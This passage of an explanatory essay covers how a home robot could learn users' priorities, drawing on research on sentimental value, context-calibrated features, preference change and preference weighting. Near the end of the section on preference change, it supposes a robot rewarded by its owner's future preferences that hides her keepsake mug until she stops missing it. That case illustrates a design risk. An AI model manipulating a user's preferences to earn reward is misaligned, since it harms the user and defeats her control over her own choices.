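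Ownership alone also makes people value things more. People tend to demand more for something they own than they would have paid to get it, which is called the endowment effect. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler demonstrated it in 1990 with coffee mugs that cost $6 at the Cornell University bookstore. They gave mugs to 22 of the 44 students in a class and let owners and non-owners trade. Because the mugs were given out at random, about 11 should have changed hands if ownership did not affect value. No more than four sold in any of the four rounds of trading. The median owner wanted at least $5.25, while the median non-owner would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75.

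A later experiment in the same paper helped explain the gap. Some students received a mug and named a selling price, others named a buying price, and a third group, the choosers, said how much money they would take instead of a mug. Sellers and choosers faced the same options, a mug or cash, but only the sellers already had a mug.

| Group | Median value of the mug |
|---|---|
| Sellers | $7.12 |
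| Choosers | $3.12 |
| Buyers | $2.87 |

The choosers' figure was close to the buyers', so most of the gap came from the sellers' reluctance to give up their mugs. The sellers had owned them for only a few minutes and would presumably have swapped them for others from the same box. The effect is also far too small to explain Maria's valuation. Sellers asked about 2.3 times as much as choosers, which would raise a 2-euro mug to about 4.60 euros, while Maria would pay up to 300 euros to keep her father's.

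A robot should still account for the endowment effect. Breaking a mug takes something away from its owner, so the selling price is a better guide to the loss than the buying price. For Maria's other mug, the correction doesn't change what the robot does, since 4.60 is still below the 5 points at which it would take the detour.

### What people treasure

For *The meaning of things* (1981), Csikszentmihalyi and Rochberg-Halton interviewed eighty families in the Chicago suburb of Evanston and the city's Rogers Park neighbourhood about their feelings towards common household objects. They looked for three-generation families and used census data to cover a range of incomes (Csikszentmihalyi and Halton, 2012, *Procedures and interview notes*; Halton and Rochberg-Halton are the same person). According to an earlier article by Csikszentmihalyi and Halton, they interviewed over 300 people.

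Apparently drawing on the same research, the Illinois State Museum's *At Home...in a House Subdivided* lists the objects that each generation most often called special. Stereos came first for children, followed by televisions and furniture. Furniture came first for parents, with photographs sixth, while photographs came first for grandparents. The museum's explanation is that children cherished things they could physically interact with and grandparents cherished things that encouraged reflection.

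These rankings could improve a robot's defaults a little, for example by making it more careful with photographs in an older person's home. But "special" is broader than "sentimental", and a child may call a stereo special because it plays music. The lists also rank only categories, so a robot cannot learn from them which of the grandparents' photographs matters most. And the survey dates from the 1970s, when a family's photographs were nearly all on paper.

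Russell Belk suggested in 1988 that people's belongings form part of an extended self, which runs from what is "me" to what is "mine". The design study *I wouldn't choose that key ring; it's not me* describes later research showing that a possession that no longer fits its owner can matter as much as one that does, because it represents a period of life the owner has left behind. A robot that had learned only its user's current tastes might therefore choose to give away things that matter to her, such as the T-shirt of a band she stopped listening to at twenty.

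In 2000, Kent Grayson and David Shulman studied possessions that people consider irreplaceable because even an exact replica could not have the same meaning. They argued that these objects serve as evidence. For example, a ticket stub helps confirm to its owner that a concert happened because the stub was there that night. A perfect copy can't serve as evidence in this way because it was never at the concert.

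People can easily say they would refuse a copy, but Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom gave young children what looked like a real choice in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008). They showed the children a scientific-looking machine that could supposedly copy any object. It was really a conjurer's cabinet, and a hidden accomplice inserted the replicas. With ordinary toys, the children showed no preference for the original. But according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter refused to let the machine copy the object they took to bed every night, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

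Distrust of the machine would not explain this result, because the children were more willing to accept copies of other toys. They may still have worried that a copied blanket would smell or feel wrong, but a second study makes that less likely to be the full explanation. Children often valued one of Queen Elizabeth II's personal possessions more than an identical copy, although they had no comforting memories of it. They did not show this preference for another kind of valuable object. Even young children therefore seem to care who owned an object, and price alone does not produce the preference.

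A more recent study, *Conversing with Objects toward Fluid Human and Artificial Identities during Life Transitions* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gave a chatbot to 12 international students newly arrived in the Netherlands. Every evening for two weeks, the chatbot asked them to find and photograph an object with a certain quality, such as one that made them happy. It then introduced itself as that object and asked about their day. Its lines were scripted, so the students supplied nearly all the content. The researchers judged that the student's relationship with the object had influenced 82 (61%) of the 135 valid conversations. They saw no influence in 39 and lacked the information to decide on the rest.

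Many of the treasured objects would have looked worthless to a cleaner. One student chose a metro card from a trip to South Korea, which reminded her of an idol who had helped her through painful times. Another decided against buying a new cap because his old one had been to the Alps with him, and he told the old cap that he was not betraying it. A third was so fond of her hand moisturiser that she cleaned the tube. She presumably buys another when it runs out, in which case she is attached partly to the product and not only to one tube.

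When Xu and colleagues first tested the chatbot, they let people choose any object, and people mostly chose whatever was nearby, whether or not it meant much to them. The researchers then added prompts about happiness, memories and relationships to make people look around. The final sample was small, and the prompts encouraged students to find meaning in their things, so the 61% is not an estimate of the share of household objects that are keepsakes. But the early test suggests that nearness is a poor sign of an object's value, and that people may overlook their own keepsakes unless asked about them in the right way.

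### How attachment changes over time

The pleasure of a new possession usually wears off, a process psychologists call hedonic adaptation. *Sentimental value and its influence on hedonic adaptation* (Yang Yang and Jeff Galak, 2015) reports seven studies on whether sentimental value slows this process. Yang's 2015 dissertation of the same title, on the same research, compared Christmas gifts with things people had bought and tracked them for up to nine months. The objects became less useful over time, but their sentimental value usually did not decline.

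Yang (2014) explained this by treating happiness with an object as a weighted sum of two parts, one from its features and one from its sentimental value. The greater the sentimental value, the less the features count. Martinovich (2016), in *Sentimental Value*, illustrates the research with a bicycle that might be either a purchase or a present from a loved one. Suppose its features are worth 8 points when new and 4 after a year of rust. If the owner bought it and cares only about features, happiness falls from 8 to 4. If it was a present with a sentimental value of 9, and features have a weight of 0.3, the figures are:

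new: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.7

after a year: 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why rust is weak evidence that someone wants to get rid of a bicycle. There is less evidence on how sentimental value changes over decades, or after a quarrel with the giver. Keyte (2026), in a doctoral study of possessions that included uncherished gifts, describes their meaning as waxing and waning. Even when average sentimental value hardly changes over nine months, individual objects may have gained or lost a great deal of it.

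Photographing a keepsake can make it easier to part with. In 2017, Karen Winterich, Rebecca Reczek and Julie Irwin described a donation drive in six student residence halls at Penn State. Posters in some halls encouraged students to take a photo of their sentimental clutter before donating it, while posters in the others only asked for donations. Students in the halls with the photo message donated 613 items, 15% more than the 533 donated in the other halls. This is modest evidence, because unusually generous students in just one of the six halls could account for much of the difference. The count also doesn't show how many of the extra items were keepsakes.

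The effect is plausible if part of an object's worth lies in the memories it brings back. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Presents with presence*, a summary of research on heirlooms as gifts, separates this memory value from essence value, the sense that something of the previous owner is still present in the object. A photograph can preserve memory value but probably not essence value. Windsor similarly points out that a new print of the grandfather's portrait shows the same face but is not the print that the family handed down. The students also chose for themselves what to photograph and give away. A robot therefore could not assume that photographing a user's keepsakes before throwing them away would console her.

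### What a robot has to allow for

Sentimental value belongs to a particular object, so a robot needs a separate record for each treasured one. A robot whose vision system labels both of Maria's mugs "mug" could give the wrong one to charity. It would need to tell them apart, by the chip for example, and keep track of them through the dishwasher and back to the cupboard. Two objects should share a value only if they have the same history, like the two prints in the album. If one print is lost, the value of the other should rise.

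A camera can detect some hints of sentimental value, such as an engraved date, a child's drawing in a frame or a message written inside a book, and these would justify extra care. But Windsor notes that people usually cannot tell what a keepsake commemorates by looking at it, so the robot should use some caution before doing anything irreversible to an object that looks like rubbish, such as a pebble or an old metro card.

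Buying a replacement does not undo the loss of a keepsake. A planner that counted a broken mug as a loss of 2 euros would wrongly treat a new mug as full compensation. For many keepsakes, the owner's estimate of the loss can still be finite, since Fletcher accepts that people would give up a keepsake for a good enough offer. After an accident, a daughter may want to glue the pieces of her father's mug together or simply keep them, because they are still pieces of the mug he used. A robot that promptly threw them away would make the loss worse.

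Attachment can fade or turn into dislike, so a robot should date each stored value and be able to revise it. Negative values need care in a planner that adds up expected losses. Suppose a user comes to hate a vase from a former partner, and the robot records its value as −50. A 10% chance of breaking the vase would then count as a gain of 5 points, giving the robot a reason to reach past it carelessly. A safer design would treat negative values as zero when calculating losses from accidental damage. The user could still ask the robot to remove the vase.

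A robot can damage a keepsake without breaking it. Windsor describes a grandmother's cookbook whose stained and dog-eared pages show which recipes the family followed. A cleaning robot might flatten the corners, remove the stains and record the job as a success. Washing a dead husband's jumper would remove his smell, and tidying his desk would destroy the arrangement he left. According to Fletcher, places can also have sentimental value, so moving things around can do harm even if every object survives. But the student with the moisturiser cleaned it out of affection, so a ban on cleaning treasured things would also be wrong. Fletcher suggests that we may only be required not to damage or destroy other people's keepsakes. If a robot does not know whether a stain matters, this is a reason for it to leave the stain alone until the owner has said what she wants.

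## How the situation changes what matters

Maria's robot could know exactly how much she values her father's mug and still handle it wrongly, because the right behaviour also depends on the context. The context can change in several ways, and each calls for a different correction to what the robot has stored.

### Four kinds of change

Sometimes the facts change, and the same movement has different consequences. For example, the mug beside the laptop may now be full of coffee. Maria's values haven't changed, so the robot only has to detect the coffee.

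The importance of a feature can also change. Maria minds the same delay far more when guests are at the door than on a quiet afternoon.

Her underlying preference, meaning the general trade-off she wants the robot to make, may change too. She might at first put the safety of her things ahead of speed, then decide after two years that she would rather have a quick tidy every day and accept an occasional breakage.

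Lastly, the available options can change. If a chair blocks the detour, the robot has to take the short route past the mug or leave the shelf alone. Suppose Maria tells it to go ahead. She has picked the better of two options, but a robot that recorded her choice without the chair would conclude that she no longer cared about the mug. (Answers that shift with the wording of a question are a separate problem, since nothing in the room has changed.)

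| What changes | Example | What the robot should revise |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The mug is full | Its record of the room |
| A feature's importance | Guests are at the door | How much a second of delay counts for now |
| The underlying preference | Maria now prefers speed to care | Her stored weights |
| The options | A chair blocks the detour | Its plan, and nothing about Maria |

Whether a change in the situation counts as a change in the facts or in what matters depends on which features the planner uses. If one feature is the chance of wetting the laptop, filling the mug with coffee raises the value of that feature and leaves every weight the same. Many planners have only a cruder feature, such as distance from the laptop. Filling the mug doesn't change the distance, so the planner has to change the weight it gives to distance.

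Separate records help a robot keep facts about a scene apart from a user's preferences. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gave a robot arm one memory for the user and another for the scene. In one demonstration, the user was a vegetarian and the scene memory listed a carrot under the lid of a pan. The robot lifted the lid, detected meat, corrected the scene memory but kept the user's diet on record, and served nothing.

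### Calibrated features

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue that a new situation often changes how important a feature is, which they call its saliency, without changing the underlying preference. In their example, a robot can pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. The person wants safety in both cases, and the heat only makes the robot's distance from the stove matter more. Traditional methods would treat the hot stove as a new task and learn its reward function from scratch.

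Their method adds a layer between the features and the weights. An ordinary feature, such as distance from the laptop, gives a number from 0 to 1. A calibrated feature takes that number together with the full state of the scene and returns a new number from 0 to 1:

calibrated feature = function of (ordinary feature, state)

In the simulations, the state was a list of 23 numbers. Twelve gave the position and orientation of the robot's hand, nine gave the positions of a laptop, a stove and a person, and two described the context, such as how hot the stove was and how full a cup was. For each feature, a small neural network had to learn from people's answers which of the 23 numbers mattered.

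The robot collects these answers through contextual feature queries. It shows a person two states and asks in which one the robot better respects a single feature. For laptop distance, one picture might show an empty cup close to the laptop and the other a full cup in the same place. Most people would pick the empty cup. A person can also answer that the two states are equal, as they might for two positions near a stove that is off. Because the question is about one feature rather than overall preference, someone in a hurry and someone very cautious could give the same answer.

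To learn from the answers, the robot needs a rule that connects them to numbers. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If states A and B have calibrated values a and b, the model gives the probability that a person picks A as

P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If two states have equal values, the model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. If their values are 1 and 0.2, the higher-valued state gets about 69%, so the model allows for people who sometimes answer inconsistently. Training adjusts the network to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. An "equal" answer counts as half a vote for each state, which pushes their values together. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues weighted these answers ten times as heavily as the others when training the features, because they are the evidence that a feature has stopped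 mattering.

The robot then keeps the calibrated features fixed and learns their weights. It shows the person pairs of states again, but now asks which one they prefer overall. The same formula applies, with the total reward, a weighted sum of the calibrated features, in place of a single calibrated value.

### A cup beside a laptop

Suppose the robot is carrying a cup past Maria's laptop. Let d be the distance from the laptop, scaled so that 0 is touching it and 1 is as far away as the robot can get. Let f be the fullness of the cup, from 0 to 1. Maria's answers have taught the robot this calibrated feature:

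calibrated laptop distance = 1 − f(1 − d)

When the cup is empty, the feature equals 1 at every distance, so the robot gains nothing by keeping away. When the cup is full, the feature equals the distance d, so it increases as the robot moves farther away. Maria's weights are 0.7 for the laptop and 0.3 for a short route. These are rewards, so the robot picks the route with the higher score.

| Cup | Route | Calibrated laptop distance | Shortness | Score |
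|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Near (d = 0.2) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.00 |
| Empty | Far (d = 0.9) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 |
| Full | Near (d = 0.2) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.44 |
| Full | Far (d = 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 |

The robot takes the near route with an empty cup and the far route with a full one, although Maria's weights don't change. It switches when the cup is a little over a third full (f ≈ 0.37). A robot that used plain distance with the same weights would score the routes at 0.44 and 0.75 however full the cup was, so it would take the far route even with an empty cup.

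The robot can reuse the same calibrated feature for someone with other priorities. An impatient flatmate might give the laptop a weight of 0.3 and a short route a weight of 0.7. With a full cup, the near route then scores 0.76 and the far one 0.55, so the robot takes the near route. It only had to learn two new weights, because the flatmate agrees with Maria about when a cup endangers a laptop.

But the unchanged weight of 0.7 is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Multiplying out Maria's laptop term gives

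0.7 × (1 − f(1 − d)) = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.7f × d

The part before the plus sign is the same for both routes, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The rest is plain distance with a weight of 0.7f, which is zero for an empty cup and 0.7 for a full one. A planner with a fixed weight and a calibrated feature therefore always chooses the same route as one with a plain feature and a varying weight, so Maria's choices between these routes cannot show whether her preference stayed the same. The claim that it did is useful only if the robot can apply what it learned to new tasks with fewer questions.

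A rival approach does not separate importance from preference. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) lets a person's whole pattern of preferences vary with the situation and assumes that similar situations have similar patterns. An exoskeleton is a wearable device that assists a joint, and the settings that feel comfortable depend on how fast the wearer is walking or how much they are lifting. Baek and colleagues analysed data from nine adults who had tried at least five settings in each condition. They estimated each person's preferences using only five settings per condition, then compared the result with an estimate from that person's full data. Sharing answers between neighbouring conditions, rather than learning each condition separately, raised the average correlation between the two estimates from 0.644 to 0.720 for ankle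 devices and from 0.476 to 0.526 for elbow devices.

In the simulations, sharing what the robot learned between similar situations made the estimates worse when preferences did not vary smoothly. A cup fills gradually, so what a robot learns about a half-full cup is a fair guide to one that is two-thirds full, but many changes in a home are more abrupt.

### Results with simulated users

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm at a table. In separate tests, the arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness and a utensil of varying sharpness. They compared their method with one that learns many different reward functions at once, in the hope that what the functions have in common will capture the effects of context. They measured how often the learned reward was higher for whichever of two states the simulated user truly preferred.

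The new method reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many preference queries. With 5 to 10 of these queries, it was more accurate by up to 14.9 percentage points. That largest gap came at five queries, where it reached 80.2% accuracy and the best competing method reached 65.3%. The tenfold reduction applies only to queries about overall preference, and excludes the 100 or 300 queries each method had already used to learn its features.

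The largest gains came in tests where context affected just one feature and the researchers directed all 100 early queries at it. When context affected all three features, the gains shrank to between 3.9 and 9.8 points. The simulated users also answered according to weighted sums of calibrated features, as the method assumes, and real preferences may not fit that form as closely.

The researchers report that the robot saw too few examples of some situations because it drew its pairs of states at random. It failed to learn that distance stops mattering when the cup is empty or the stove is off. That error mostly wastes time. With a full cup, however, the learned feature gave low values almost everywhere, even in places far enough from the laptop to deserve a high one. If it gave 0.1 to both routes in the example, the near route would score 0.37 and the far one 0.19, so the robot would carry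 a full cup close to Maria's laptop.

### Twelve people and their variations

The researchers also asked 12 people, aged 22 to 65, to teach the robot their own preferences. Each answered 100 queries about how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, and another 100 about how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. Each round of 100 took an estimated 8 to 10 minutes.

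Participants then rated four versions of each learned feature without knowing which was which. On a scale from 4 to 28, the average was 12.3 for plain distance, 19.4 after 25 queries, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. Around 50 queries seem to be enough, which takes about five minutes per feature. That is reasonable for one object, such as a stove, but the time would add up across a house. Participants were judging coloured maps of where the robot's hand could go, so the ratings don't show how they would feel about a robot moving around them with a knife.

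Before each round, the 12 participants wrote down what they wanted. Six wanted sharper utensils kept further away, and seven wanted more distance from a hotter stove. The others wanted variations on these general patterns. One wanted a zone of personal space that no utensil would enter, however blunt, and another wanted more distance from a hot stove "except when there's a spatula in hand". A single reviewer sorted the answers, and some people counted under the general patterns may simply have written less, so it is uncertain how much preferences varied.

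Some of these variants count against Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' suggestion that the effect of context is independent of what a person prioritises. They reason that a cold stove makes distance largely irrelevant for everyone. But one participant wanted the robot's hand kept out of a circle around the stove and did not mention heat, and another wanted it kept away from the space directly above the stove even when the stove was off. Two people could therefore have identical weights and still need different calibrated features. A robot can reuse what Maria has taught it about stoves when she gives it a new task, but it should be more cautious about applying it in her neighbour's kitchen.

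The task was also easier than it would be at home because participants were told to think about sharpness or heat. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would identify the relevant context without help, although the person with the spatula did come up with an extra condition.

### A mail robot trained on a survey

An older experiment produced a robot that varies its behaviour with the situation but treats all users alike. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), by the roboticist AJung Moon, describes a robot that is delivering mail in an office building and finds someone at a lift without room for both. The researchers asked eight people about twelve versions of the scene, which varied by whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was inside the lift or waiting for it, and whether they were carrying nothing, carrying something heavy or using a wheelchair.

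Respondents ranked four possible behaviours: yielding, doing nothing, telling the person to get out, and explaining that the mail was urgent and asking whether they were in a hurry. A learning algorithm then tried out behaviours in each scenario and earned the most reward for the one the respondents had ranked highest. The top-ranked behaviour was explaining and asking whenever the mail was urgent, and yielding whenever it was ordinary. Across the twelve scenarios, only urgency changed the top choice; the wheelchair and the heavy box made no difference to it.

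The robot had the conversation option only because the researchers had listed it. Without it, the respondents would have had to choose between delaying urgent mail and ordering someone out of a lift. The robot would then have learned different behaviour, even if their preferences had been the same.

According to Motherboard's *how to teach manners to a robot*, the robot could choose a response once it had the facts of the scene, but it could not recognise those facts on its own.

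The Open Roboethics initiative, the group behind the survey, told visitors to its *ori code* page that their answers would directly affect what the robot did. Pooling opinions is a sensible way to program a robot for a shared lift, where it meets strangers and has no time to learn about each of them. It would work badly for Maria's shelf, because the robot could learn from a survey that people want more care with fragile things when nobody is in a hurry, but not that one chipped mug is a keepsake.

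A robot could start from the common pattern and then adjust it for each user. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) takes this approach with a software assistant, which learns from a large set of simulated people before adapting to a real one. About half the participants in the utensil study shared a general pattern, so a robot that started from it would need to ask many users fewer questions. The others would still need a way to correct the robot's starting assumptions.

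### A fire, an anniversary and a bereavement

If a preference is stable, the old behaviour should become right again once an unusual situation ends. Suppose there is a fire in Maria's home. During the evacuation, the floor that protects people still comes first, so the robot must not block a doorway with its arms full. If it can then carry out one object, it should choose the laptop, worth 1,200 points to Maria, over the mug, worth 300. But if she has backed up her files and insured the laptop, losing it might be only 100 points of trouble, and the robot should take the mug. Either way, it can drop its usual care about scratches. The fire changes the facts, the options and the importance of time, but Maria still wants what she wanted before it. When she moves back in, the robot should return to its detours and not conclude from the evacuation that she no longer minds broken crockery.

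A preference that applies only on an anniversary is harder for the robot to learn. Suppose Maria drinks from her father's mug once a year, on his birthday, and leaves it on the table overnight. On every other evening she wants used cups washed and put away. A calibrated feature could handle this if the state included the date, but the 23 numbers that described a state in the simulations did not. Rare days also make the problem of random examples worse. If the robot drew 200 states at random from the whole year for its 100 queries, there would be a 58% chance that none fell on the birthday.

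Common ways of tidying up a user's record would also lose the anniversary. *CarryOn* stores lasting preferences and keeps temporary instructions only for the current conversation. "Leave the mug out tonight" sounds temporary, so a robot that followed this rule would have forgotten it by the following year. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of whether AI systems understand their users, treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible sign of real change, so an exception on one evening a year would very likely count as noise. The exception fits better as a conditional preference, "I leave the mug out on his birthday", which has the same form as "I like X when tired", an example in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026). That paper's software does not count such a remark as a change of mind.

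The theory fits bereavement least well. While Maria's father was alive, his mug was an ordinary cup to her, but his death made it a keepsake. The robot's old way of treating the mug will not become right again next week, or after the funeral.

One defense of stable preferences comes from George Stigler and Gary Becker, who proposed in 1977 that people's tastes stay the same and that apparent changes come from accumulated experience. On this view, Maria always wanted to keep things that connected her with people she had lost, and her father's death made the mug one of those things. This is a reasonable description of what happened, and a robot could use it. If the robot knew that Maria had kept her grandmother's things, it could take extra care with her father's from the day he died.

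For a first bereavement, though, the robot has no such evidence. It could ask Maria in advance what she would want, but she may not know, because people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they do. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin named this pattern projection bias. A preference general enough to explain any change after the fact doesn't help the robot choose what to do either. If Maria had thrown the mug away, for example, one could say that she had always wanted to avoid painful reminders.

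Grief can also change what a person wants without any new fact to explain it. Maria might be unable to look at the mug in March and drink from it every morning by September, though she can name nothing that happened in between. *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, notes that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do. Its own model also lets them change without a measurable change in belief, or when someone discovers a possibility they had not foreseen. A calibrated feature can represent Maria's change only if some number in the state changed with it. The date did, but it would fit any other change over those months equally well.

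### Evidence that preferences change

Some data suggest that sizeable changes in preferences are fairly common. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants named a new event they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, between two and five of those ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The share was 45.7% for changes of at least two points and 6.6% for changes of at least four.

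People's ratings also vary from one fortnight to the next for no particular reason, and the 17.5% includes that variation. Nearly all the participants were under 40, most worked in data annotation or AI training, and they chose the events themselves. The result is weak evidence about someone whose father has just died, but it suggests that giving a robot permanent settings is unwise even for ordinary life.

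Li and colleagues also tested whether AI models can detect such changes. They gave 25 models six months of simulated conversation in which a user mentioned a life event but not the new preference that followed from it. The models then had to pick which of five replies best suited the user. The most accurate model was right 52.8% of the time, and all 25 did worse on preferences that had changed. When they were wrong, all 25 showed a small bias toward the outdated preference, choosing it 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly.

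Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27% and 58% on a sample of 200 questions when given only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. Robots that plan with such models would therefore benefit from being told about a change directly. Even then, an update can go wrong. The *CarryOn* robot chose all 24 steps correctly when making sandwiches to a remembered preference, but 20 of the 24 after the user revised that preference.

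A bereaved user may not announce a change in words the software can recognise. The instructions in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* tell a model to look for phrases such as "but now" and "changed my mind about". "My father died on Tuesday" contains no such phrase. Waiting for a repeated pattern in Maria's behaviour would be no better, because the robot might put the mug in a charity box before a pattern appeared.

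If Maria's preferences will change, the robot also has to know which ones to follow. Suppose she tells it in the first week to throw out everything her father left at her home. She may be glad of the empty cupboard for years, or she may regret the decision by summer. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss this kind of problem in *Preference Change* as choosing for changing selves. If Maria agreed, the robot could put the things in a sealed box, which would give her the empty cupboard and let her decide later whether to keep them.

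Following Maria's later preferences is also risky, because the robot can influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents a formal model in which the same event can have one value under a person's earlier preferences and another under their later ones. It compares eight ways of defining an AI system's goal when preferences change. Each one either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical. If a robot were rewarded according to the preferences Maria will have next year, it could earn a high reward by hiding the mug until she stopped missing it and then clearing the shelf by the short route.

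## Rankings, weights and prohibitions as ways for users to set priorities

Users can save a robot a lot of guesswork by telling it what matters to them. They might rank their belongings by importance, move a slider marked "care" or tell the robot "never touch this". Each kind of setting makes the robot behave differently, sometimes in ways the user did not intend.

### What each setting commits the user to

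Suppose Maria gives the robot a list: laptop, mug, vase. If the robot treats the list as a ranking, it can only compare the complete loss of one object with the complete loss of another. It should save the laptop if it can save just one object. But it can't determine from the ranking whether to let the mug fall or catch it at a 10% risk to the laptop. Maria values the laptop at 1,200 points and the mug at 300, so the robot should catch the mug, because the expected loss from risking the laptop is 0.1 × 1,200 = 120 points, which is less than 300.

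A planner that adds up expected losses must first turn the ranking into numbers. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, mention a standard way, the rank order centroid method, which averages all sets of weights that fit the ranking. For three items, the weights are in the ratio 11 : 5 : 2. With the laptop fixed at 1,200 points, the mug would get about 545 and the vase about 218. The robot would then spend 20 points' worth of time unloading the whole shelf to avoid a 10% risk to a vase that Maria values at 40. A simulation study, *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, found that asking people for ratios between weights could lead to better decisions than asking for a ranking, depending on how much random error their answers contained.

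Maria commits herself to much more if the robot treats the same list as a strict order, in which the first item always takes priority. The robot would let the mug smash rather than accept a 0.1% risk to the laptop, an expected loss of 1.2 points. The mug and the vase would hardly ever affect its choices, because they count only when two plans carry exactly the same risk to the laptop.

Ignoring small differences in risk can fix this, but it can also make the robot's preferences circular. Suppose the robot picks the faster of two plans if their risks differ by less than one percentage point, and the safer one otherwise. Plan A takes 20 minutes and carries no risk, plan B takes 10 minutes at 0.8%, and plan C takes 5 minutes at 1.6%. The robot prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C. Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that people who compare options this way can have circular preferences too. The robot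 can avoid them by keeping only the plans whose risk is less than one percentage point above that of the safest plan, here A and B, and choosing the fastest of these, B. This is the slack method from the first section, with safety ranked first instead of the task.

Numerical weights set the rate at which a robot trades one priority against another. Suppose Maria counts the 30-second detour round the shelf as a loss of 0.5 points, or 1 point per minute. With the mug at 300 points, each percentage point of breakage risk counts as a loss of 3 points. By setting these weights, she has agreed that the robot should spend up to three minutes to remove each percentage point of risk, and that it may accept that risk to save more than three minutes. The rate is the same for the first minute as for the fortieth, although she may hardly notice a short delay and be furious about a long one.

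A flat prohibition such as "never touch the urn" needs no number, which suits Maria, who refuses to assign a value to her father's ashes. But it also stops the robot from dusting the urn or moving it away from a leaking pipe. The ban is what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a side constraint, a limit on what an agent may do, as opposed to a goal, which is an outcome the agent should bring about. If a bracket gives way and the urn starts to slide, the robot can obey the ban by letting it fall. It can also knock the vase into the urn without breaking the ban. To protect the urn itself, Maria would have to add an exception for emergencies and a limit on indirect risks.

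### Why an importance slider needs a range

Suppose the robot's app has a slider for care and another for speed, each running from 0 to 10. Maria sets care at 9 and speed at 5, presumably meaning that care matters nearly twice as much. The planner cannot compare percentages with minutes directly, so it converts each feature to a score from 0 for the worst available plan to 1 for the best:

total = 9 × care score + 5 × speed score

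If the slowest plan takes 10 minutes longer than the fastest, one minute is a tenth of the range and is worth 5 × 1/10 = 0.5. The worth of a percentage point of breakage risk depends on the gap in risk between the safest and riskiest plans. If they differ by 1 percentage point, that point is worth 9 × 1 = 9, equivalent to 9 / 0.5 = 18 minutes. If they differ by 50 percentage points, one point is worth 9 × 1/50 = 0.18, equivalent to about 22 seconds.

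Maria's own rate is three minutes per percentage point. The table gives the care setting that would produce this rate, with speed left at 5.

| Range of breakage risk | Worth of one percentage point with care at 9 | Care setting that matches Maria's values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 18 minutes | 1.5 |
| 6 percentage points | 3 minutes | 9 |
| 50 percentage points | about 22 seconds | 75 (off the slider) |

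Her settings are right only if the range happens to be 6 points. They can also become wrong without her changing them. If a software update makes the planner consider a plan with a 50% risk of breakage, the range widens and the robot becomes less careful in choosing among the sensible plans, even though it would never pick that one.

Decision analysts have known about this problem for decades. Parnell and Trainor state that "there is no mathematical definition of importance weights", meaning weights that people give without considering a range. The usual remedy is swing weighting, which goes back to a question Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa posed in 1976. The person imagines every feature at its worst level and decides which one to move to its best level first. For Maria, the worst case might be a visit that takes ten extra minutes and carries a 6% risk to the mug. Removing the risk is worth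 18 points to her and removing the delay is worth 10. She would therefore remove the risk first and rate the time saving a little over half as much, giving weights of 9 to 5. If the risk were only 1%, removing it would be worth 3 points and she would remove the delay first.

People find it hard to account for an attribute's range when they weight it. Parnell and Trainor report that their students say they understand swing weights but then go back to judging importance. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking people for weights. Weights from direct questions about importance did not change with the range. Weights from the swing method and from trade-off questions, which ask how much of one thing people would give up for another, did change, but less than they should have.

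*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports Fischer's results on an index where 0 means people ignored the range and 1 means they fully adjusted for it. Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. However, trade-off questions were biased toward the most important feature, giving it more weight than the other methods did.

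An adjustment of 0.62 may not be enough. In Monat's example, a buyer who cares mainly about price compares an Accord at $16,100 with a Cavalier that costs $15,900 but is worse in every other respect. If price keeps its weight of 0.7 and the $200 difference spans the whole price scale, the Cavalier wins by 7.0 points to 3.0. With fully adjusted weights, the Accord wins by about 8.2 to 1.8. With an adjustment of 0.62, the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

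Monat recommends fixed scales instead. The person chooses the ends of each scale from experience, such as $4,000 and $6,000 for a television, and keeps them whichever options are on offer. A robot's app could do the same by labelling the ends of the care slider "no breakages" and "one breakage in ten visits". This would stop the reckless plan from changing the meaning of Maria's setting. But she would still have to think about the labels when she moved the slider, and the experiments suggest that many people wouldn't. It seems safer to ask her directly, "Would you wait three more minutes each visit to avoid one breakage in a hundred visits?"

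### Preferences that people construct as they answer

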